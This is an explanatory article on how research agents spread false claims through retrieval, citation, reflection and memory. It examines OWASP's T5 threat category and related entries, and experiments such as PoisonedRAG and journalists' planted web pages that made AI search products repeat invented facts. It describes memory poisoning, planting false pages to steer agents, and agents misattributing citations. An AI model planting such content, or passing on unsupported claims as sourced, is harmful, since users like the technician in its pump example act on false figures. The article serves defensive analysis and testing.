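# Cascading hallucinations in AI agents: how false retrieved claims are quoted, cited and reinforced by reflection

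## How an agent retrieves, quotes, cites and reviews

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it is given. A hallucination commonly means a fluent statement from the model that is false or that nothing in its material supports. A cascading hallucination is a false claim that later steps of an AI system, or other AI systems, accept and build on. This happens mainly in agents, which are language models run in a loop. An agent plans, calls tools such as a search engine, reads the results and decides what to do next. When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, it leaves one wrong sentence for a person to catch, but an agent may run searches based on that sentence, copy it into its notes, attach a source to it, approve it in a review and store it for a later job.

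Research agents are the clearest example, because their product is claims with sources attached. OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit all search many sources and write a report from them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, reports that such systems increasingly share one design: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize.

### From question to report

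While it writes, a model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window. The window has a fixed maximum length, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). It holds the user's request, the pages the agent has opened and everything the model has written so far. The window fills quickly. In *Context engineering*, a tutorial from the AI company Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) built a small research agent and had it read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. By the end of the run, the window held 335,279 tokens, 96 percent of them file contents. A model with a limit of 200,000 tokens would have stopped after the third turn. Models with larger windows can keep going, but they tend to recall details less well as the window fills.

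Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named by Lewis and colleagues in 2020, puts outside text into the model's context window. In the basic version, a program splits a collection of documents into chunks and adds the chunks most similar to the user's question to the window. The model then writes its answer from them. The program doesn't check whether the chunks are true.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) calls this static retrieval and contrasts it with an agent's search, which takes several steps and adapts to what it has found. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the agent's version to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns the top few results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of preview text. A fetch returns the text of one page. The agent repeats these until it has an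 evidence pool D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, and the model then writes the report r from the user's question q and the pool:

r = f(q, D)

The world appears in that formula only through D. The same is true of the three qualities on which the paper judges a report: its grounding in the pool, G(r, D), its consistency across sources, C(r, D), and how completely it covers the question, U(r, q). If the pages in the pool agree with one another but are wrong, a report that conveys them accurately can do well on all three.

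Each turn of the agent's loop starts from the results of the previous turn. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarizing. The agent plans its actions, including the wording of search queries, and an external search engine returns pages. The agent then summarizes the pages into claims, which it uses to make the next plan. A mistaken summary in an early round can therefore change which pages the agent sees later. Much of this design goes back to ReAct (2022), in which Yao and colleagues had a model alternate written reasoning with actions and read each result before reasoning further. The full record of one run, including its plans, searches, notes, reviews and final answer, is called the trajectory.

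Larger systems divide the work among several agents. In the system Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent writes a plan and creates subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search more or finish. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which reader agents extract snippets from documents, an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a "mini-report", and a writer composes the final text from the mini-reports. A sentence in the final text may have been rewritten three times after being taken from the web page.

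### Notes, citations, reviews and memory

Because the context window is finite, an agent on a long job has to replace what it has read with something shorter. The agent prompt in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) includes a "summary" action for this. The model condenses the earlier turns, keeping what it identifies as important, and then works from the condensed version. Anthropic calls a similar operation compaction. In Isabella He's demonstration of compaction, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced the whole conversation, including file contents. The agent then ran two keyword searches and wrote its final answer without reopening any documents.

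In another check in the tutorial, the summary had kept all three central facts but none of the three obscure figures from appendix tables. This is only a mild illustration, because those figures were expected to be lost and the check looked only for short strings such as "18". Still, figures such as pressure ratings and dosages often appear in appendix tables.

Systems attach sources to statements at different stages. The reader agents in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* put an identifier on each snippet as they extract it, so that the source can stay attached to the text. Anthropic's 2025 system finished its research first and then passed the findings to a separate "CitationAgent", which went through the report and the source documents to locate a passage for each citation. Anthropic says this step ensures proper attribution. However, because each sentence is written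 before the search for its support begins, the agent may cite a passage that is on the same subject but does not support the claim, an error called misattribution. Quotations can also differ from the source, because the model generates the quoted words afresh unless the software pastes the passage in.

In reflection, a model reviews its own output and revises it. One call to the model produces a critique of the draft, and another uses the draft and the critique to produce a new draft. A reflection loop repeats these steps, usually until the model finds no more problems or reaches the limit on rounds. Two 2023 papers gave the technique much of its present form. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, had a single model write, criticize and rewrite an answer without further training. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, had an agent write down what went wrong in a failed attempt and keep that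 text for the next one.

The errors a review can catch depend on what the model is given. If it has the draft and the agent's notes, it can find places where they disagree. It will probably miss a wrong number that appears in both, unless it learned otherwise in training or the agent searches again.

With long-term memory, the model writes notes to files outside the context window and reads them back in a later session. In the tutorial's example, an agent that has learned in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate used in ageing research should build on that finding in the next session instead of rediscovering it. This saves a good deal of work, but the agent also skips that work when the finding is false.

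### A false page and a false reading

An agent can end up with a false statement in its report by faithfully repeating a false page or by misstating a true one. A retrieved error is a false statement in a page or document that the search returned. An unsupported claim is a statement by the agent that its retrieved pages do not support.

Only the misstatement is a hallucination in the strict sense. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines the term as output inconsistent with the model's training data or input. It treats whether a statement is true of the world as a separate question, called factuality, which must be checked against an authority outside the model. In its example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because the Paris games had taken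 place by then, but it is not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the model's training data and input. A correct answer can also be a hallucination. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

By this standard, an agent that copies a false page has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. This holds even if the page contradicts the model's training data. Bang and colleagues count a conflict with training data as a hallucination only when the input neither supports nor refutes the statement, and here the input supports it.

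The strict sense is a choice, though, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every such definition makes one implicitly. In their framework, calling an output a hallucination requires first specifying a reference world W (what counts as true), a view V (how much of W the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under W and P. An agent that copies a false page therefore passes if the reference world is the retrieved pages, but fails if it is the real world. Their worked example of RAG stipulates that the retrieved documents are correct and override the model's memory, which is a reasonable rule for testing how closely a model follows its sources but a poor one for deciding whether to trust an answer about a pump.

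Comparing an agent's report with the page it retrieved will expose a misstatement, but not an error that was already on the page, because the report and the page match. Detecting that error takes another source or a measurement. The evaluation that Zhan and colleagues built can miss such errors because it tests each claim only against the documents the agent retrieved. It sorts failures into fabrication, where no retrieved document supports the claim, and misattribution, where only an uncited one does. A claim copied from a false page therefore counts as supported.

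Either failure can start a cascade, because the next step receives only a sentence, which looks the same whichever failure produced it. The term "cascading hallucination" therefore has to cover retrieved errors too, even though it fits them loosely. It comes from *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP's definition starts from inaccurate information that the agent itself generates. Not every false claim starts a cascade. Zhan and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of planned actions were based on earlier hallucinated content in each of the five agents whose planning they could observe.

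### Where a claim gains standing

A claim gains evidence when an independent source supports it, meaning one that did not copy or derive the claim from another source being counted. It gains standing when a reader, or the agent's next step, has more reason to treat it as settled. Ideally the two increase together. In a research agent, a claim can gain standing without gaining evidence at four points: when several pages repeat it, when the agent cites it, when the agent reviews its own work, and when the agent stores the claim or passes it on.

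A search can return several pages that repeat a statement from the same origin, and in the agent's context window this looks like agreement. Zhan and colleagues found that agents more often ignored evidence that appeared in few passages than equally relevant evidence that appeared in many, so a copied statement may have an advantage over a correct one that appears only once. Citation then gives the statement a visible source, but even an accurate citation shows only that the page contains the statement, and a misattributed one points to a page that doesn't.

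After self-review, a draft counts as checked, even if its wording hasn't changed and the agent compared it only with the notes it came from. When the agent then stores a statement or hands it to another agent, the statement tends to lose its provenance, the record of where it came from and which steps changed it. A note that began as "a reseller's blog gives this figure" becomes the figure alone, and a later session or another agent treats it as already known.

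In a hypothetical example, a maintenance technician asks a research agent for the maximum operating pressure of a particular water pump. The maker's data sheet, a PDF on the company's website, gives 6 bar. A reseller's product listing, a buying guide and a plumbing blog post all give 9 bar. All three copied the number from the same article, written by a language model, without citing it. The agent's search returns the data sheet and all three pages.

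## What the OWASP category T5 covers

If the agent reports 9 bar and the technician relies on it, a security team would probably classify the incident under T5, "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", from OWASP's *Agentic AI*. The category fits only partly, because it describes how a false statement gains influence inside an agent or a group of agents but barely covers the search that brought the statement in.

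OWASP is best known for its Top 10 lists of common software weaknesses. Contributors to the agent catalogue include employees of SAP, Palo Alto Networks and Intuit, and its reviewers include researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and NIST, the US standards institute. OWASP's lists are voluntary, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to the catalogue or embed it in products. All three hold posts in the OWASP project, so this is OWASP's own account of its influence.

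The catalogue supports threat modelling, in which a team sets out what it is building, what could go wrong, how to respond and whether the response was enough. A threat belongs in the catalogue if it could plausibly happen, so OWASP doesn't have to show how often it does.

OWASP dates the document to 17 February 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*, a secondary source, that was version 1.0a and had 15 threats. Version 1.1, released in December 2025, has 17, and the additions are probably the last two, T16 and T17. Sotiropoulos and colleagues called it "a minor update" to align the catalogue with the new Top 10. Version 1.1 still has a passage explaining why supply-chain risk is not a new threat, although T17 now lists it as one. OWASP's page still gives the February date and shows no version after 1.1. The account of T5 below follows version 1.1. Anything written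 about T5 before December 2025 refers to the earlier text, which may differ.

### Two definitions and four scenarios

OWASP defines the problem twice. The general definition, in the chapter on threat modelling, covers cases where an agent generates inaccurate information and its memory, its tools or its exchanges with other agents then reinforce it over several decisions. This definition does not require an attacker. In OWASP's example, one agent mistakes an anomaly in a financial transaction for legitimate activity, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it.

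The entry in the threat table, by contrast, describes attacks that exploit a model's "tendency to generate contextually plausible but false information", which can spread through systems and disrupt decisions. According to the entry, false information can also affect which tools the agent calls. For instance, a research agent might search for fittings rated for 9 bar because an earlier step produced that incorrect number.

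OWASP names reflection, self-critique and memory recall as ways for a hallucination to compound within a single agent, but it doesn't explain how a review could strengthen a false claim instead of removing it. Among several agents, the false claim spreads through what OWASP calls inter-agent communication loops. One agent's output becomes another's input, and it may come back to the first agent looking like confirmation.

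OWASP sorts its threats under six yes-or-no questions about the system. T5 falls under the question of whether the agent relies on stored memory to make decisions. OWASP counts the record of the current run as short-term memory, so the answer is yes for nearly every agent, even one that keeps no notes between jobs.

All four attack scenarios for T5 begin with someone giving the agent false information. In one, an attacker inserts false product details into a sales agent's responses. The details accumulate in long-term memory and logs, and the misinformation gets worse in later conversations. In another, the attacker plants a false treatment guideline in a medical system, which builds on it until the recommendations endanger patients.

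In the API scenario, an attacker introduces invented endpoints into the agent's context, and the agent leaks data by calling them. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another, and an endpoint is an address that receives such requests. OWASP doesn't explain how calling a fictitious endpoint leaks data. Presumably the attacker controls the address, or the agent puts confidential data in a request that others can read. In the foreign exchange scenario, an attacker injects false exchange rates, and agents negotiate transactions at unrealistic values. OWASP lists capital loss and market instability as the results.

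By the strict definition of hallucination, these scenarios hardly begin with one, because an attacker supplies the falsehood and the agent repeats it. OWASP also gives a T5 example with no attacker, in which a smart-home security agent hallucinates a policy and signals to other devices that failed access attempts are low risk. OWASP lists no T5 threat for two other example systems it works through, an office assistant and a program that processes expense claims. The omission is odd for the office assistant, which can access a user's emails and files and summarizes them on request.

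### Where T5 meets its neighbours

T1, Memory Poisoning, covers cases where someone plants false data in an agent's memory. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker keeps reinforcing a false pricing rule until a travel-booking agent registers chartered flights as free. This example is hard to distinguish from the sales scenario under T5. A workable rule is to use T1 for the planting of false data and T5 for its spread, though some incidents will need both. For example, if a competitor edits the agent's notes file to read 9 bar, the edit belongs under T1, but T5 fits better if the agent writes 9 bar into the file after an ordinary search.

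T12, Agent Communication Poisoning, covers attackers who manipulate the channels between agents. Its scenarios include a "misinformation cascade", so it also overlaps heavily with T5, but the category chosen for an incident affects which controls are applied. OWASP's controls for T12 start with cryptographic message authentication, which verifies who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. That would stop a forged message, but not a genuine one in which a reader agent passes on 9 bar from the reseller's page.

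Two other related entries come from a separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* covers false or misleading output that appears credible. It lists hallucination as a major cause, but biases introduced by training data can also contribute. T5 also covers what happens when the agent or neighbouring agents reuse the output. An earlier version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM09* on overreliance, covered "people or systems" that trust false output without confirming it, and in an agent, that system is often the agent itself at its next step.

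LLM08:2025, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, matters more for a research agent, because OWASP refers readers to it for the retrieval problem. Many RAG systems store each chunk of text with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning, and find relevant chunks by comparing embeddings. OWASP names knowledge poisoning, hallucination amplification and indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved text, as security risks of RAG. The agent catalogue leaves the details of all three to LLM08. It mentions permission-aware vector databases, data validation pipelines and continuous monitoring for poisoning as measures. A company can apply these to its own document store, but they help less when the agent searches the open web, where the company controls neither the reseller's page nor the search engine that ranked it.

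T6, Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation, includes a scenario called the "Reflection Loop Trap", which is easy to confuse with T5's reflection route. An attacker sends an agent into endless or excessively deep self-analysis, which uses up its resources until it can no longer make decisions in time. Under T5, by contrast, the agent finishes but gives a wrong answer. Limiting the number of review rounds prevents the trap but does little to prevent T5, since an agent can approve the 9 bar figure in a single round.

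### From T5 to the Top 10 and AIVSS

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025, has no entry named after hallucination. Judging by their titles and descriptions, ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning) and ASI08 (Cascading Failures) appear to cover most of T5's subject. Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarise ASI06 as memory poisoning that changes behaviour long after the original interaction, and ASI08 as false signals that cascade through automated pipelines with growing impact.

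A draft of *ASI08* describes a cascading failure as one that starts from a single error, "whether a hallucination, malicious input, corrupted tool, or compromised memory", and passes from one agent to another. By listing accidents alongside attacks, it makes clearer than T5 does that no attacker is needed. However, the draft doesn't cover an error that a lone agent reinforces through reflection, because that error never reaches another agent. ASI06 might cover it, but "poisoning" suggests that someone put the error there on purpose. An accidental error in a single agent, which T5 includes, therefore has no obvious place in the Top 10, unless the published text of ASI08 is broader than the draft.

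The launch post names a real incident for six of the ten entries, including an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06. It names none for ASI08, although it later describes the whole list as "not theoretical risks".

AIVSS is OWASP's scoring system for the security risks of agents. Version 0.8 ranks ten core risks by how severe experts judged them to be. Agent Cascading Failures is third, and Agent Memory and Context Manipulation is sixth. Neither title includes the word "hallucination", so a team scoring a T5 incident has to choose between them or score both.

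AIVSS scoring starts from CVSS 4.0, the general scheme for rating software vulnerabilities, and adjusts for ten "risk amplification factors" and for the mitigations in place. A CVSS rating depends partly on what access an attacker needs and how complex the attack is. These criteria are hard to apply when a reseller copies a wrong number in good faith, because there is no attacker. A team could instead score the case in which someone plants the page deliberately, as long as it records that assumption. The amplification factors measure how far an agent's capabilities raise the severity of a weakness. They don't measure whether a false claim is reinforced or weakened from one step to the next, so a high AIVSS score would not show that the agent is likely to repeat the 9 bar figure.

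### An attack that needs no attacker

In the pump case, the 9 bar figure came from outside the agent by accident. The word "attack" in T5's name leads people to look for an intruder, and a search of the access logs would find nobody. OWASP's general definition covers accidental falsehoods only in the agent's own statements, and in the four scenarios the outside falsehood comes from an attacker. A team therefore has to read T5 more broadly than either the definition or the scenarios. Attackers still belong in the analysis, because someone could publish the same three pages on purpose to make the agent report 9 bar.

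A more serious gap for research agents is that the T5 entry doesn't discuss quotation or citation. The nearest control is in OWASP's Playbook 2, which requires the source of each memory update to be recorded. That helps an operator trace a stored note, but it doesn't establish whether the cited page supports the sentence in the report, or whether the page is right. Because OWASP also refers retrieval to LLM08, T5 largely leaves out repetition across pages and citation, two of the four points at which a claim gains credibility.

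In the threat table, OWASP recommends output validation, behavioural constraints, validation against several sources, ongoing correction through feedback loops, and a second validation before AI-generated knowledge is used in critical decisions. But reflection is a feedback loop, and OWASP lists it among the ways errors compound. Recommending feedback loops makes sense if they bring in new information, such as a pressure test or a correction from the pump's maker. OWASP doesn't specify this, so a builder could follow the advice by adding another round of self-review.

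Validation against several sources has a similar weakness. In the pump case, a check that counts pages instead of independent sources would confirm the wrong figure. OWASP does acknowledge that the second validation faces the same scaling problem as T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, where reviewers who receive too many requests start to rush their approvals.

For T5, OWASP reports no experiments, no count of incidents and no estimate of how often an error survives from one step to the next. This is normal for a threat catalogue, but it means that T5 is not evidence that cascades are common. The low figure from Zhan and colleagues is not a rate for the whole category either, because it covers only the path from an agent's own hallucinations into its plans.

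*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) is narrower than T5 and presents what it calls the first formal mathematical definition of cascading hallucination for multi-step agentic RAG, with four named types and operational definitions of the quantities involved. It argues that current detectors mostly judge single outputs in isolation and so miss the steps that led to them. Unlike T5, its definition is precise enough for two teams to check that they are measuring the same thing, but it covers only one kind of pipeline.

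Still, there is a good case for keeping T5 broad. Some controls, such as checking the maker's data sheet, work whether an attacker planted the error, a reseller miscopied a number or the model made it up. A team often can't tell the cause when it first finds the error, and requiring proof of intent would delay the response. A broad category also makes it clear who is responsible for the problem. Without T5, a security team could pass a false pressure rating to the people responsible for model quality, who might treat it as one bad answer and never check the notes file. T5 works well as a heading in a risk register, as long as each entry identifies the original error and the steps that spread it.

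### The controls in Playbook 2

OWASP groups its detailed controls into six playbooks. Playbook 2 covers T1 and T5 together, and it is almost entirely about memory. It has 19 distinct controls, plus one that the document prints twice, in three steps:

- The "proactive" step applies before the agent commits anything to memory. Scan new entries for anomalies, accept only trusted sources and protect long-term data with cryptographic validation. Log access to memory. Isolate sessions from one another. Let the agent retrieve only what its current task requires. Limit how long it keeps data, according to sensitivity. Record the source of every update. Have other agents and an external check validate changes that will persist. Check new knowledge against trusted sources, which OWASP calls probabilistic truth-checking.
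- The "reactive" step deals with suspected corruption. Watch the memory logs for unexpected updates. Validate suspect entries again. Recheck stored knowledge for drift and misinformation. Roll back to an earlier validated state. Keep snapshots that make a rollback possible. Flag memory that changes unusually often.
- The "detective" step aims to stop false knowledge from spreading. Compare new knowledge with established facts. Keep information from unverified sources out of decisions. Track how each piece of knowledge developed. Put updates under version control. Analyse patterns of memory access for long-term anomalies.

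Many of these controls protect against intruders and leaks, and they wouldn't correct the 9 bar note. Session isolation keeps users' data separate. Cryptographic validation can show that a note hasn't changed since the agent wrote it, but not that the note is true. Comparison with established facts could even do harm if the agent stored 9 bar first, because the correct figure would then look like the anomaly.

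The measures that come closest to addressing the pump problem are recording sources, tracking how knowledge developed and keeping unverified information out of decisions. They preserve the provenance needed to trace the 9 bar figure to a reseller in a later session. OWASP gives no test results for any of the 19 measures.

### A sample entry for a research agent

The entry below applies T5 to the pump agent. It covers cases with or without an attacker and starts with the search, before the agent has stored anything.

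| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The maximum operating pressure in the report, and the notes file that later jobs read. |
| Entry point | Web search results. The false figure may be an honest copying error, or someone may have planted it. |
| Path | The search returns the maker's data sheet (6 bar) and three pages that copied one article (9 bar). The agent's summary keeps only 9 bar. The report cites the reseller's listing, which does give 9 bar. The review compares the draft with the summary and finds no conflict. The agent saves "maximum 9 bar" without a source, and a later job to choose a relief valve starts from that note. |
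| Harm | The technician runs the pump at up to one and a half times its rated pressure, which could cause a leak, a burst casing or an injury. The later job may select a valve that opens too late. |
| Control | For safety limits, accept only the maker's document for the exact model. If retrieved pages disagree, show every figure with its source and ask a person to decide. Save a figure only with its page address, the supporting passage and the date, and check it again before a later job uses it. |
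| Test | Put the four pages in a closed test collection and run the task 20 times. At each step, record whether the agent has 6 bar, 9 bar or both. The agent passes if every report gives 6 bar or shows the conflict, and no run saves 9 bar as settled. Then remove the data sheet and repeat. The agent should now report that it found no figure from the maker. |

The test has to use the whole trajectory, because the final report can't show where the agent lost the correct figure. If the agent never opened the data sheet, the team needs to change how the agent searches. If it opened the data sheet but left 6 bar out of the summary, better search won't help, because the fault is in the note-taking.

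## Judging retrieved pages: how a false claim gets in

The pump agent's search results included the maker's data sheet, which contains the right answer. The model can still put 9 bar in the report if it relies on the other three pages. Experiments since 2024 have shown that models often adopt a false statement from a retrieved page, even when they would have answered correctly without the page or could have found better pages by searching again.

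### How a page comes to be wrong

Some pages contain honest mistakes. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times article, gives an example from AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. An overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. The overview linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

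Other pages were once correct but are now out of date. If the pump's maker changes the casing and lowers the pressure limit, the old data sheet may stay online for years. The error is hard to catch because the page comes from the right publisher and the agent quotes it accurately. The only sign of the error is the page's date, which a program that extracts the text may drop.

Machine-written copies are a third source of error. A site owner can have a model rewrite other people's articles in bulk, so a single hallucination may appear on many sites. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) describe a two-stage decline in which machine-written pages first crowd other sources out of search results, and then low-quality or hostile pages get in. Agents can also add machine-written articles to the web themselves. In simulations from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence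 and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), false beliefs reached 84 to 88 percent of agents on average when agents could find one another's articles by web search, compared with 7 to 30 percent without search.

Finally, someone may plant a false statement for a search engine or an agent to find. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues, showed that a few crafted passages in a document collection could control a RAG system's answers to chosen questions, according to Search Engine Journal. On the open web, the motive is often commercial, and the planted text may be an ordinary blog post.

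A true page can mislead an agent too. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplemented search collections with documents that correctly answered a slightly different question from the agent's. Across 12 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case. For the pump agent, such a document might be the data sheet for a larger pump in the same series, which correctly gives that pump's limit as 9 bar. Nothing on the page is false, so this isn't a retrieved error, and checking the page's accuracy would not catch the problem.

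### The update that never happened

Lily Ray works in search engine optimization (SEO), the business of getting pages to rank well. In *The AI Slop Loop*, she recounts asking Perplexity for the latest news in her field and getting details of a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google. A core update is a broad change to how Google ranks pages. Ray knew at once that something was wrong, because Google hadn't named its core updates in years and already had a search feature called Perspectives. Both pages Perplexity cited were machine-written posts on SEO agencies' blogs. Her X post about it, reproduced by the marketing site Stan Ventures, is dated 26 September 2025.

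The story then appeared on more sites, and when Ray wrote her longer account in 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were still describing the update as real. She thinks a model hallucinated the update in one article, automated sites copied that article, and other automated sites copied them. She calls this a working theory. She identified the two posts behind Perplexity's answer but not the page where the story began, so the case is good evidence that a search product cited false machine-written pages, but weaker evidence of how those pages came to agree.

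In January 2026 Ray ran her own test by publishing a machine-written article on her blog about another invented core update. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real. When she asked about the pizza, the overview repeated the detail and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also picked up the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's formal communications.

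Ray argues that these systems treat repetition as consensus. Her test suggests that they may accept a claim even without repetition, since her site was the only one making it.

### The hot-dog championship

Ray's blog is well established in her field, which may have helped. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tried the same thing on a personal site with little traffic. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first based on an invented championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours the claim appeared in Google's Gemini app, in AI Overviews and in ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to the BBC article that Ray quotes. A single test is not enough to rank the four products.

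In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a second article, about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for the subject while they talked, and the overview listed officers Germain had made up. Germain also says that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider imitated him with an article ranking herself first at eating hot dogs, but the AI product she tried still named him. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, although the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, a correction can strengthen the claim it corrects. A search engine may return the correction because it is about the same subject, and a model that fails to detect the correction may count the page as another mention of the claim.

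Google told the BBC that "data voids", subjects with little published about them, can lead to poorer results. A spokesperson also told the Times that most such examples are searches nobody would really make. Germain's test does fit the description of a data void, because no accurate page about hot-dog-eating journalists existed to compete with his. But information about product specifications can be nearly as sparse. A pump's pressure limit may appear on only four pages, and a technician has a real reason to search for it.

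### What Oumi measured

In the third case, the startup Oumi measured how often AI Overviews are wrong. For the Times, it ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The overviews were accurate 85 percent of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported what the overviews contained. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives these results for 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3, the ones whose cited passages Oumi could locate:

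| Result | Overviews | Share of all 1,609 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The cited passages supported 67 percent of the 4,876 individual claims in these overviews. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and one incidental detail could keep an overview out of the top row.

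A different pair of figures was repeated most widely. The Miami Herald text reports that the share of correct answers with incomplete support rose from 37 percent under Gemini 2 to 56 percent under Gemini 3. Webb gives the same percentages, but as shares of all answers, in a comparison of only 158 questions. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 percent. Even with 158 questions, the rise from 37 to 56 percent is unlikely to be chance, so the decline in support is probably real.

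Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The grading was also largely automatic, with GPT-5 judging correctness, Oumi's own model judging whether the sources supported the answers, and people checking small samples. Oumi has a commercial interest in the method because it sells tools for building such models. Oumi also couldn't see exactly what text Google had given Gemini.

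The 9 percent error rate doesn't show how often a false page caused the error, because the model can also misreport a correct page. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview answered that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him. The cited passages supported about half of the claims in the incorrect overviews, so an accurate citation doesn't show that the whole answer is right.

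### When a page contradicts what the model learned

A model may already have learned an answer in training when it reads a page. Researchers call the answer it would give without the page its prior. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured what happens when a page conflicts with the prior. They asked six models 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses, sports records and news, first with no document and then with a document containing the answer. In some versions of the document, they had changed the answer by a known amount.

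When a model's prior answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31 percent. When only the document was right, both used it about 90 percent of the time. Following the document is therefore useful on the whole. A model that ignored all documents would avoid their false figures but also miss their corrections.

The models adopted large errors less often than small ones. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The 45 mg figure is one and a half times the true dose, just as 9 bar is one and a half times the pump's true limit, and errors of that size tend to look reasonable.

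Models also took the document's answer more often when they assigned a lower probability to their own. Few models will have learned the pressure limit of a particular pump, so the pump agent would have little knowledge to check a wrong page against.

A strong prior can also lead a model to reject a true claim. The Times describes an AI overview that denied the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan directly above a news article about it. The Times doesn't explain the error, but a model relying on training data from before his death would answer that way.

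*ClashEval* used models from 2024 and gave them a single document in its main test. Agents can search for more documents, but recent ones still adopt false claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 research tasks, wrote a false conclusion for each and generated documents that supported it. They tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. On average, 54.7 percent of reports endorsed the false conclusion when a supporting document was planted, and none did without one. Reports that only mentioned or rebutted the conclusion didn't count.

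Before the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with access to search check each document, and kept only the documents that all five classed as misleading. Those five included all three models that later ran the open-source agents. So when writing reports, these models often missed falsehoods that they could detect when asked to verify a document. The agents adopted a document's conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports if the document arrived before the research began and in 44.2 percent if it arrived partway through, but far more often if it arrived just before the final write-up, when little checking remained.

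In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) invented the subject matter so that agents could not answer from their training. They generated four small webs with 15,476 articles in total, in which several articles supported each true fact. When they put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although it could search and read for up to 100 rounds. The agents seldom searched more when the evidence conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the other five models tested are older, so current models may do better.

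### What makes a page persuasive

People judging a web page may look for references, a careful tone or a publisher they trust. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether models respond to similar features. They gave models pairs of real web paragraphs that supported opposite answers to a contested question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which answer each model chose.

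Relevance to the question mattered most. A paragraph won much more often when the researchers added an opening line stating that the text was about that question. Scientific references and a more confident tone made little difference, and sometimes reduced a paragraph's chances. A buying guide with the heading "What is the maximum pressure of this pump?" could therefore beat a data sheet that gives the figure in a table.

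Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their test couldn't show whether a publisher's name matters. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) with 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, product or place. The tables differed in one value, and each carried the name of an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. This preference might extend to a manufacturer's data sheet, though the test didn't include manufacturers.

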